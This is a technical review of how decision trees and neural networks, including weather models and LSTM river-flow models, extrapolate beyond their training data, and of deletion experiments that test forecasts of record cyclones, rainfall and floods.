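A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts, for each box, the average training outcome inside it. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so the prediction stays constant however far the input moves beyond the data. Random forests average many trees, and Watson points out that they cannot predict values beyond those in the training data. A tree does not have to predict a constant in each box. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) adds a smooth curve with an error range to each box, so that a prediction can follow the local trend for some distance before it returns to a preset value.

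In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), holding predictions constant beyond the training range led to very large errors. One input reached 15.3 in the test data, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in training. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, scored −12.46 and −113.44 on two of the quantities it predicted, where always predicting the average would score 0. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely, but bases this on a test set with one exceptionally stressful day.

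Polynomial networks multiply the outputs of their layers together. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime, a polynomial network of degree $N$ extrapolates along each direction as a polynomial of degree at most $N$. They trained one on $x^3+x^2-10x+5$, and it stayed close to the curve outside the data, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line. On $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the polynomial network extrapolated correctly when its training data covered all directions but failed when the data contained only positive inputs. Extra flexibility can also make extrapolation worse. Xu and colleagues tested networks whose units square their input, and found that two-layer networks continued a quadratic correctly but four-layer networks, whose output can be a polynomial of degree eight, did not.

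Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. This widely used step rescales the values in a layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If a large input doubles, the values in the layer roughly double too, and the rescaling cancels the change. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network within finite limits, whatever the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to predictions that grow indefinitely.

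A network whose output is limited can still be wrong, and if the process keeps growing, it eventually will be. Limits did help when Ziomek and colleagues trained models on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for a network without it and 0.27 for XGBoost. All of them had scored about 0.6 on small proteins, so the difference could not have been predicted from the ordinary test scores.

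### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks that process images or text tend instead to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single answer a model could give without using its input. For a network trained on squared error, that answer is the average training outcome.

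They tested this on eight datasets and with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network knew from photographs, and product reviews by new customers. The better a simple classifier could tell a set of these inputs from the training data, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues propose that training tunes each layer's weights to a small number of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, until the output depends mostly on the biases. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best constant answer. They prove parts of this mechanism, but only for deep ReLU networks that sort inputs of limited size into two classes.

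There are exceptions. Altering images of digits to fool a classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated each person's age. Its estimates rose, perhaps because rough texture resembles wrinkles.

The same ReLU network can give predictions that approach a constant on some unfamiliar inputs and continue in straight lines on others. Xu and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and make it larger, whereas a blurred photograph has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar pattern. If a ReLU network has no biases except a constant $c$ added at the end, its output is $c+g(x)$, and doubling every input doubles $g$. If an unfamiliar pattern gives $g=0.01$, the output is very close to $c$. The same pattern at 1,000 times the size gives $g=10$, so the output still grows in a straight line.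 Some networks cannot grow like this, because they use layer normalisation or because their outputs are probabilities.

If the same holds for rivers, the type of novelty matters. A storm of a familiar kind but record size could make a ReLU network extrapolate in a straight line, while violent rain on deep snow could move its prediction towards the river's average flow. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one. Watson cites a climate study in which Hernanz and colleagues tested machine-learning models of surface air temperature outside their training data, and the neural networks predicted constant values.

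### Does a lack of variety explain the failures?

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, propose a general reason why physical laws extrapolate better than networks. They argue that a network combines many building blocks of the same type, which lack "structural variability", measured by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. For example, $e^{cx}$ satisfies $y'=cy$ and $\sin x$ satisfies $y''=-y$. The order of the equation matters because oscillation requires at least a second derivative.

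The main proposition concerns a model that sums blocks, all of which satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever the model's weights. For any such model and any margin $M$, there is a smooth function that fits the data as closely as you like, but every function the model can produce differs from it by more than $M$ at some point.

The proof relies on the solutions of one such equation forming a limited family. We choose a smooth function outside that family and multiply it by a large number, which moves it as far from the family as we want. We then add a narrow bump at each data point so that the function fits the data. The bumps in the published proof are not always tall enough to do this, but taller and narrower ones would work.

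The proposition has little bearing on ordinary neural networks, because tanh or sigmoid units with different weights do not all satisfy one linear equation. The proof measures the difference over an interval that contains the data, so the large gap may lie between two data points, and the result is not specific to extrapolation. A model that lacks variability in this sense can still extrapolate perfectly. For example, a model restricted to functions of the form $a\sin x+b\cos x$, which all satisfy $y''=-y$, can do so if the process has that form too.

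A second proposition shows that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the data. This fits the behaviour of the saturating networks above, but it does not apply to ReLU or GELU networks.

Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid sub-networks of different depths and compared the result with a standard sigmoid network. Outside the training range, the combined network reduced the mean squared error from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On the tanh function, which levels off, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the new design cut the error by 23% over the shortest forecast window and by 1% over the longest. These results suggest that the design can help near the data. But every sub-network consists of sigmoid units, so by the second proposition their sum also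 levels off to a constant and cannot follow a sine wave for long.

### What squared error rewards

The error measure used in training can also lead to poor predictions of extremes. Expected squared error is smallest when the prediction is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, which was 28 mm for the river with a 10% chance of a 100 mm flood. Under absolute error, the best forecast would be the median, 20 mm, which would be the same if no flood were possible.

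Squared error gives a rare, large miss more weight than absolute error does, as *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. However, such misses are often too few to affect the average error much. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) adds that squared error implicitly assumes normally distributed errors, which does not suit rainfall. Training with squared error penalises models too little for missing rare heavy rain and can lead them to predict negative amounts.

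One remedy is to give rare events more weight. In the training data for HRRRCast, a regional weather model, more than 90% of samples contain only low-intensity events. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes a loss function that gives errors in rainfall and radar reflectivity up to three times the weight when the event is rare and intense. Tripling the weight of the 100 mm outcome in the river example would raise the best forecast from 28 to 40 mm. The new forecast would be closer to the outcome if the flood came, but too high on average.

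A network can avoid this compromise by predicting a probability for each possible value. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates this with a quantity that can be 0, ½ or 1. A network trained with squared error forecasts the mean, ½, even where the outcome is either 0 or 1. A network trained with cross-entropy, a loss function for probabilities, can assign ½ zero probability.

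Measurement errors in the inputs also pull predictions towards the average. If the true relation is a straight line, random errors in the input multiply the fitted slope by $1/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. With $r=0.5$ the factor is 0.8, so a storm with 100 mm more rain than average changes the prediction only as much as 80 mm more should. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) stresses that this bias remains even with unlimited training data. A model that relies on inaccurate rain measurements would therefore tend to underestimate large floods even if its record contained many of them.

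## Experiments that remove the extremes from the training data

Researchers use experiments to find out what a weather network will compute for a storm stronger than any in its training data, because nobody can work this out on paper for a network with millions of weights. They pick a threshold, delete every event beyond it, retrain the network from random weights and test it on events beyond the threshold. They then know how far the test events lie from the training data, which is rarely clear for a real record-breaking event. They can also train a second network on the full data. If the second network forecasts a test storm and the first does not, the first failed because it lacked the deleted examples.

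An early version of the test used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that crudely describe rising and sinking air. Their solution traces a butterfly-shaped path that never repeats. Messori and colleagues recall a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori, whose network reproduced the path almost perfectly after training on all of it but performed very poorly on any part that they had removed from the training data.

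### Training without strong tropical cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the test on a real weather model, FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical data. FourCastNet is a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables over the whole globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding the output back in as input extends the forecast to several days.

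They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level in its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the ERA5 data a pressure of 988 hPa corresponds roughly to category 3, and they counted a cyclone as category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They then prepared five versions of the training data for 1979–2015:

| Version | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
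| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every time step with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random cut | The same amount of data, chosen at random from time steps without strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Time steps with a pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Time steps with a pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |

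The researchers trained five networks for each of the five versions, starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. The test storms were the 20 category 5 cyclones in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023, including one that never occurred but was produced by mistake by the physics-based model behind ERA5. The study's *Supporting Information* (2025) lists 13 of the 20 in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so the five networks for each version produced 5,100 forecasts.

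The result is clearest for Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour within a day in September 2023. The networks trained on the full data and on the random cut forecast this strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached pressures below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen very slowly. None of their 255 forecasts reached a pressure below 980 hPa within five days.

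The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a cyclone reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day. After that, the predicted storms strengthened much more slowly, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the cyclone had passed 988 hPa, so that the starting state was already outside the training data, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards pressures they had trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable.

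Networks trained on the random cut did about as well as those trained on everything, so having a quarter less data does not explain the failure on category 5 cyclones. All three versions had similar errors on the usual measures, including global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of category 5 cyclones, which depend mostly on the large-scale winds that carry a storm along. A forecaster who checked only those scores would have had no warning that the network trained without the extremes would forecast a moderate category 3 storm when a category 5 was coming. Nothing in the forecast itself would have looked wrong either.

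### Which other storms help

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. These did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms outside the tropics get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air, and very low pressure in them often comes with light winds. A network receives the whole state of the atmosphere, so its input differs between the two kinds of storm even when the pressure is the same.

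Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones, but with those from the Atlantic and elsewhere, predicted that every category 5 storm in the Western Pacific would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also predicted that all four storms there would strengthen. Both sets of networks still did worse overall than those trained on all the data, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

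The network seems to have learned, at least partly, a rule for tropical cyclones in general. It could have learned separate rules for each ocean instead, because the inputs reveal where a storm is, for example through the coastlines and mountains.

Did it learn the physics, then? Sun and colleagues checked one law that strong cyclones obey closely above the lowest layer of air. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the inward pull of the pressure balances the outward push on the circling air:

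$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $Z$ the height at which the air has a given pressure, $V$ the wind speed around the centre, and $f$ a number that describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy the equation at all distances from the centre, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 km. Forecasts from the networks trained on the full data violated it at least as much as forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones. So a network can forecast category 5 storms reasonably well even when its forecasts violate the equation. The violation probably did not cause the other networks to fail, and forcing them to satisfy the equation might not have fixed their forecasts.

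### How artificial is the deletion?

The experiment shows directly that the deleted examples mattered. But deleting them also changes what the network learns from the remaining data.

Sun and colleagues had to delete each crossing of 988 hPa and the two time steps before it, because FourCastNet is trained to predict two steps ahead. If storms at 990 hPa were equally likely to be at 985 or 993 hPa six hours later, they would strengthen by 1 hPa on average. The deletion would remove the storms that reached 985 hPa and leave only those that weakened to 993 hPa. A network trained on the remaining examples would correctly learn that storms at 990 hPa weaken by 3 hPa. The deletion therefore narrowed the range of the inputs and also caused a concept shift near the threshold.

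A 40-year record that happens to miss the strongest storms also has this bias, but much less of it, because the deletion here removed a quarter of all time steps. The bias may explain part of the sudden slowdown at 988 hPa, but probably not all of it. The data for the one-ocean versions had the same bias in that ocean, but examples from elsewhere outweighed it and the networks still forecast strengthening there.

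The gap in the training data is also unusually large. The networks had to extrapolate from category 2 to category 5 without any examples in between, whereas a network used to forecast the strongest cyclone in history would have trained on many that were nearly as strong. The networks' predictions went up to about 8 hPa beyond the limit of their training data, which would be a respectable result for a storm that broke the old record by 5 hPa. An experiment that removed only category 5 storms would be closer to the problem forecasters face.

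Sun and colleagues studied only FourCastNet, an early model, and one kind of storm. They call extending the result to other models speculative, but they expect it to hold because current weather networks learn in much the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that newer AI ensembles improve cyclone forecasts in several respects, but those ensembles were trained on data that included strong cyclones, so their success does not contradict the deletion experiment.

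### Twice the previous maximum in Dubai

The idea for the cyclone experiment came from a storm over Dubai. On 16 April 2024 Dubai Airport measured 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. ERA5 gives lower values because it averages over large areas. Its 12-hour rainfall for a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm during the storm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021.

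Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, looked at how three networks handled the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm. Their totals for the whole event were only about 10% and 15% too low. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm. The third network, FuXi, got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast reached only about 25 mm. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the networks had no special advantage here.)

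GraphCast and AIFS may have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or they may have applied what they learned from equally strong storms in other regions, which is called translocation. Dubai's rain came from an ordinary low-pressure system of the kind found outside the tropics, which drew moist air northwards. Southerly wind that strong and air that moist had each occurred in Dubai before, but they had never coincided there to that degree. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, however, the training data contained many winter storms of the same type with as much rain or more. The wettest brought 126 mm in 12 hours.

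This shows only that the networks could have learned from other regions. Sun and colleagues next calculated how much a small change in the weather at each point on the globe would alter the forecast of Dubai's rain six hours later. GraphCast's forecast depended mostly on nearby weather and slightly on weather all over the world, while AIFS's depended on weather across a wide band of latitudes. They acknowledge that this does not prove translocation. Weather over the Atlantic can affect the output for Dubai even if the network learned nothing about heavy rain from Atlantic storms. Conversely, a network that uses the same weights everywhere can apply what it learned in one region to another, even if each forecast uses only local weather.

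For the stronger test, Sun and colleagues altered the training data. Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been too expensive, so they trained the existing model further on data from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in all Dubai-type storms, except in a five-by-five-degree box around Dubai. They reasoned that if GraphCast had relied on local storms, the change should not matter, because the local data were unchanged.

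The forecast rainfall for Dubai dropped from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The forecast winds and pressures remained good, as did the global scores over 72 other dates, and forecast rainfall in the tropics hardly changed. The extra training had therefore not simply damaged the model.

GraphCast clearly applies to Dubai what it learns about rain elsewhere. The test shows less clearly whether it can also extrapolate, because rainfall in the wet storms was capped and the storms were left in the training data. The altered data contained hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of false rainfall, from which the model learned that storms like Dubai's produce no more than 30 mm. Even a model able to extrapolate from weaker storms would have learned this false rule. A cleaner test would delete the wet storms and leave the weaker ones unchanged, as the cyclone experiment did. Sun and colleagues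 found no evidence of extrapolation in either study, but they do not rule it out.

### What "unprecedented" means for a network

Sixty millimetres of rain in 12 hours was unprecedented for Dubai, but GraphCast had trained on many similar storms elsewhere with that much rain. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained pressures of 970 hPa, but none in a tropical cyclone. How new an event is for a global network therefore depends on whether the training data contain an event of the same kind and strength anywhere in the world, rather than on how many local records it broke.

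"The same kind" is hard to define. For the Dubai storm, Sun and colleagues counted storms outside the tropics between November and April with more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours within 1,500 km of the centre. The definition is sensible, but they chose it after the event. Before an event, a forecaster would have to guess which differences between storms affect the network's forecasts. The cyclone experiment suggests that the ocean basin matters little and the source of the storm's energy matters a lot, but it does not provide a general rule.

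Translocation helps where data records are short, because a network can learn from decades of storms elsewhere, but it does not help with a storm that exceeds every other of its kind recorded worldwide.

A strong example in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast either. Sun and colleagues also tested GraphCast on the five wettest Dubai-type storms from 2020 to 2023, which each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included wetter ones, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Since the network fell this far short on storms within its training range, a low forecast for a storm outside that range is weak evidence that extrapolation failed.

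Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail (spectral bias), and heavy rain is mostly fine detail. Training on forecasts several days long makes this worse. If a network puts a small patch of intense rain slightly in the wrong place, it is penalised twice, once for the rain that did not fall there and once for the rain it missed, so forecasting weak rain over the whole area scores better. FuXi's training covers longer forecasts than GraphCast's, and its rain fields lose more detail. One day ahead, when the smoothing is still mild, FuXi forecast 44 mm for Dubai, well above the local maximum of 33 mm. Its five-day forecast was much lower, which rarity cannot explain because the event was equally rare at both lead times.

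### A river model with the flood supplied at its edges

Hydrologists have also trained river flow models with the high flows left out. A related test on the Mississippi did not involve deleting data. Holmberg, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating HEC-RAS*, built a network that imitates HEC-RAS, the US Army Corps of Engineers' physics-based river model. They trained it on simulations of 2002, which had a moderate flood, and 2008, which had a 50-year flood, then tested it on a simulation of 2011, which had a historic flood. The median error in water level was 0.31 feet, or about 9 cm.

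This test was easier than real forecasting. At every hour of 2011 the network received the true flow at the upstream end of its stretch and the true water level at the downstream end, which a forecaster would not have in advance. It had to predict only how the water would be distributed between those two points, not how large the flood would be. The target was also another model's output, so the test cannot show whether either model matched the real river.

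### Generating storms beyond the boundary

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a deletion test with a more hopeful result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their network, StormGen, generates hourly rainfall maps of storms that could have happened. Like AI image generators, it is a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible result. They trained it on ten years of rainfall over southeast Texas, taken from a weather model that uses radar and other observations. StormGen normally receives the first six hours of a real storm and a description of the storm to generate, such as how long it should last and how hard it should rain.

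The deletion test removed from the training data all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, as defined by a boundary in those two variables. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each of the 96 windows, and many of them fell beyond the boundary. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations, or 11 out of 32, came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms, although a fall would be expected if the network had difficulty generalising beyond its training data.

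StormGen succeeded where FourCastNet failed in good part because of the inputs Tsao and colleagues gave it. In their account of the test, StormGen received the storm's initial rainfall and a request for a storm of the extreme type, as defined from the training data, but not the storm's duration or intensity. (Their discussion of the results refers more loosely to "requested storm characteristics".) A forecaster needs to know whether the rain now falling will become an extreme storm, and here the request specified that outcome. FourCastNet had to predict that Lee would strengthen without such a request. The test also started only from storms that did become extreme, so it does not show how often the same request would make StormGen generate an extreme storm from rain that stayed ordinary.

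The boundary was also easier to cross than the one in the cyclone experiment. It depended on duration and intensity together, so the training data could still include long storms of moderate intensity and short, violent ones. StormGen may often have needed only to combine durations and intensities from its training data in a new way, whereas FourCastNet had to produce a tropical cyclone deeper than any it was trained on.

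Harvey is the most demanding case. From a single hour of rainfall near the time of landfall, StormGen generated 64 continuations that lasted 32 to 96 hours and, like Harvey, brought rain in repeated bursts. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm in the next 24 hours, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The rainfall data for Harvey show 168 mm. This was within the generated range, but the median was 60% too high.

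This matters less for a generator. An engineer who wants to know whether a drainage system could cope with a storm worse than any in the data needs a varied set of plausible storms, and can accept that some are too wet. Hydrologists already make such sets by translocating storms by hand, moving real ones from the surrounding region over the site. In a separate test that did not remove the extremes from the training data, Tsao and colleagues looked for close matches to the most severe 2% of storms. StormGen's catalogue contained a match for 45% of them, and the catalogue of relocated storms for 3%. An equally large catalogue of observed storms contained a match for 33%, which is not clearly different from StormGen's share given the uncertainty. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues warn that the storm frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them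 to estimate return periods or a 100-year level.

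## Experiments that push river-flow models past the largest known floods

Researchers can test a river model on an unprecedented flood without deleting any training data, by entering a heavier storm and checking the flow that the model computes. Most of this work concerns long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, the type used in the Swiss model that cannot output more than 73 mm a day.

*Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) describes an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, trained on 531 American river basins at once. Its inputs are the daily weather and fixed facts about each basin, such as area, soil and average rainfall, so one set of weights can predict flow in rivers that behave differently. It predicted flow more accurately than existing models, even in basins not in its training data. Its memory also tracked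 the amount of snow in a basin, although it was trained without snow measurements.

### The memory and its gates

An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called cell states, which are its memory. On day $t$ it updates each cell state $c$ and computes a hidden state $h$ from it:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The new content $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the three gates lie between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of yesterday's memory remains, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory affects the output. The network computes $g_t$ and the gates from the day's weather and yesterday's hidden states. A cell could represent snow, for example, if its forget gate stayed near 1 all winter and dropped towards 0 in the thaw.

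The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $m$ hidden states:

$$\hat y=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_jh_j$$

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and the output gate can only shrink its value, so every hidden state lies between −1 and 1. The sum is largest when each hidden state is at full size and has the same sign as its weight. Therefore

$$\hat y<b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}|w_j|$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the weather, so once training has fixed $b$ and the weights, the prediction cannot exceed this limit, however large the storm.

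For example, a network with three units, $b=5$ and weights of 20, −12 and 8, all in mm a day, has a limit of $5+20+12+8=45$. It could approach this limit only if the hidden states came close to 1, −1 and 1. If a storm produces hidden states of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.7, the prediction is $5+18+6+5.6=34.6$. If the second hidden state never goes below −0.5, whatever the weather, the practical limit is $5+20+6+8=39$.

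### Swiss rivers under a 300-year storm

Baste and colleagues used design rainfall, the statistically estimated amounts that engineers build drains and flood defences to handle. In 25 Swiss catchments with a weather station inside or nearby, they selected 201 days from the test period when rainfall was in the top 0.5% for the catchment. They replaced the actual rainfall on those days, which ranged from 34 to 139 mm, with the one-day rainfall that has a return period of 50, 100 or 300 years. In other runs, they spread a three-day or five-day total evenly over the days around the date.

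They ran the altered weather through five LSTMs of 64 units each, whose output limits averaged 73 mm a day. The highest predicted flow was 60 mm a day, at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day. The wettest day in the training data had 234 mm. They then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days. Five days at 1,000 mm would bring more rain than any location in Switzerland has recorded in a year, but the predicted flow still did not exceed 60 mm a day.

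The hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, responded very differently. The table shows the average increase when a 300-year one-day storm replaces a 50-year one.

| Events | Rainfall | LSTM's flow | Hybrid's flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

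In the first row, the share of rainfall that the LSTM converts to flow falls by about a quarter. Hydrologists usually expect this share to rise or at least stay the same in extreme storms, because wet ground absorbs less of each further millimetre. The problem is worst near the 60 mm limit. But in catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTM often predicted more flow than the hybrid did and showed little sign of levelling off.

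The hybrid's conventional part is HBV, a model that passes water through stores representing snow, soil and groundwater. The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV in parallel and averages their flows. Water that does not evaporate must stay in a store or leave as flow, and the stores release water in proportion to what they hold. The LSTM that sets HBV's parameters also stops responding in extreme storms, but this only keeps the parameters steady while the stores keep responding to the extra rain.

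The hybrid's nearly linear response is an assumption built into HBV. If the true response steepens as the ground fills with water, the hybrid will also underestimate the largest floods. Its highest prediction was 144 mm, below the 183 mm of the Chli Schliere flood. On real weather it did slightly worse than the LSTM, with a median score of 0.79 against 0.84 and a typical error of 1.22 mm against 1.08 mm on the 201 dates with their original rain. The case for preferring it in a 300-year storm therefore rests on hydrological reasoning. Baste and colleagues leave open whether its response matches that of the real catchments.

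Their experiment also changed only the rainfall. Temperature, sunshine and snow kept their original values for the day, so some combinations of inputs may not occur in nature, which could partly explain the LSTM's weak response. Choosing days that were already very wet reduces this problem but does not remove it. The design values are also for single points, whereas the models had trained on catchment averages. None of this affects the 73 mm limit, which follows from the weights alone.

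### Why heavier rain does not reach the memory

The limit does not explain why the LSTM levelled off so far below it. In the 300-year storm, the model produced only 48 mm at Andermatt and 43 mm at Pollegio-Campagna. An obvious possible cause is saturation of the memory, in which cell states are so large that tanh can hardly grow any further. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated if the absolute value of its tanh was at least 0.9. At Andermatt, the most saturated of the five networks had 37 of its 64 units saturated in the 50-year one-day storm and 34 in the 300-year storm. Even 1,000 mm of precipitation in one day did not saturate all the units.

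The update equation suggests one reason. Because $i_t$ and $g_t$ are both at most 1 in size, a single day can add at most 1 to a cell state, however hard it rains. A cell that starts at zero can therefore reach at most $\tanh(1)=0.76$ after one day, which is below the threshold. Three days could bring it to $\tanh(3)=0.995$. Three-day storms did saturate more units, about 50 instead of 32 at Pollegio-Campagna. Five-day storms saturated few additional units, because their total rainfall was not much larger and so less fell each day.

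The gates can also block nearly all of the rain's signal. Suppose a trained input gate has the value $\sigma(2-0.03r)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $r$ is the day's rainfall in millimetres. It is 62% open at 50 mm but only 0.1% open at 300 mm. A gate that works well on ordinary wet days would therefore admit almost no new content on an extreme one. Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the memory, because the input gate filtered them out or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held. Raising the output limit would not help with these storms.

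### Larger networks and more rivers

Baste and colleagues also trained LSTMs with more units, and added data from 531 American catchments to the Swiss data.

| Units | Training data | Largest flow in the data (mm a day) | Limit from the weights | Highest output in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and American | 299 | 115 | 84 |
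| 256 | Swiss and American | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Both changes raised the model's highest output, and together they nearly doubled it. But the limit set by the weights rose faster, and the output still flattened as rainfall increased. With 256 units and both datasets, that limit was high enough for a flood the size of the Chli Schliere's, but none of the design storms led the model to predict one.

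All four networks underestimated floods in their own training data, so extrapolation is at most part of the problem. The training data for the original LSTMs contained flows above 73 mm on only 66 days, about 0.01% of the total, and training used each of those days 20 times. The design of an LSTM allows training to raise the weights until the limit is high enough. Baste and colleagues could not tell whether the main obstacle was the rarity of great floods combined with a squared-error loss, noise in the measurements, or a change in how runoff forms during such floods.

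Three repairs were tested. Adding an extra penalty for the largest error raised the limit on the model's predictions above 100 mm, but the prediction for the 300-year storm at Magliaso-Ponte rose only from 60 to 63 mm, and the median score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer LSTM variant with exponential gates, which should let extreme inputs through more easily, predicted 52 mm. Replacing the final tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

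### Leaving large floods out of the training data

Other hydrologists have used the deletion method on rivers, withholding real floods rather than inventing storms, so they can compare each prediction with a measured flow. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) ran the first such test of a modern LSTM in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained it on American rivers, using only years in which the peak was no larger than the river's five-year flood, and tested it on years with larger peaks. The LSTM did best, with a median score of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Sacramento model, a conventional model made of water stores, and 0.67 for the US government's physics-based National Water Model.

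The LSTM also had the lowest average error on the yearly peaks, except for floods with return periods between 25 and 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. That model had an advantage because its developers had included large floods when tuning it. Frame and colleagues rejected the common belief that data-driven models become unreliable in extreme events, but their results show only that the LSTM compared well with two other models.

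They also tested a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory cells hold water in millimetres:

$$m_t=R_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,x_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\,m_t,\qquad c_t=(1-o_t)\,m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rain, and $i_t$ divides it among the cells in shares that add up to 1. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells without creating or destroying any. Each cell releases a share $o_t$ and keeps the rest. The predicted flow is the sum of the releases from all cells except one "trash cell", which accounts for evaporation and other losses. The water does not pass through a tanh, so the ordinary LSTM's fixed limit does not apply.

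This made predictions worse in record storms, although Frame and colleagues had expected it to help because an ordinary LSTM can lose water. The median score in the test years was 0.77, and the model typically underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 24%, compared with 17% for the ordinary LSTM.

Conserving mass was not enough, because it does not determine when the water leaves or how much goes to the trash cell. It can also make predictions worse when the rain measurements are too low. If 120 mm falls but the data contain only 80 mm, an ordinary LSTM can learn to correct the shortfall, while a mass-conserving model cannot add the missing 40 mm. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) describes two extreme floods in Oregon in which more water flowed out than the data showed falling as rain.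 The cause could have been faulty rain data, or melting snow that the study's models failed to reproduce.

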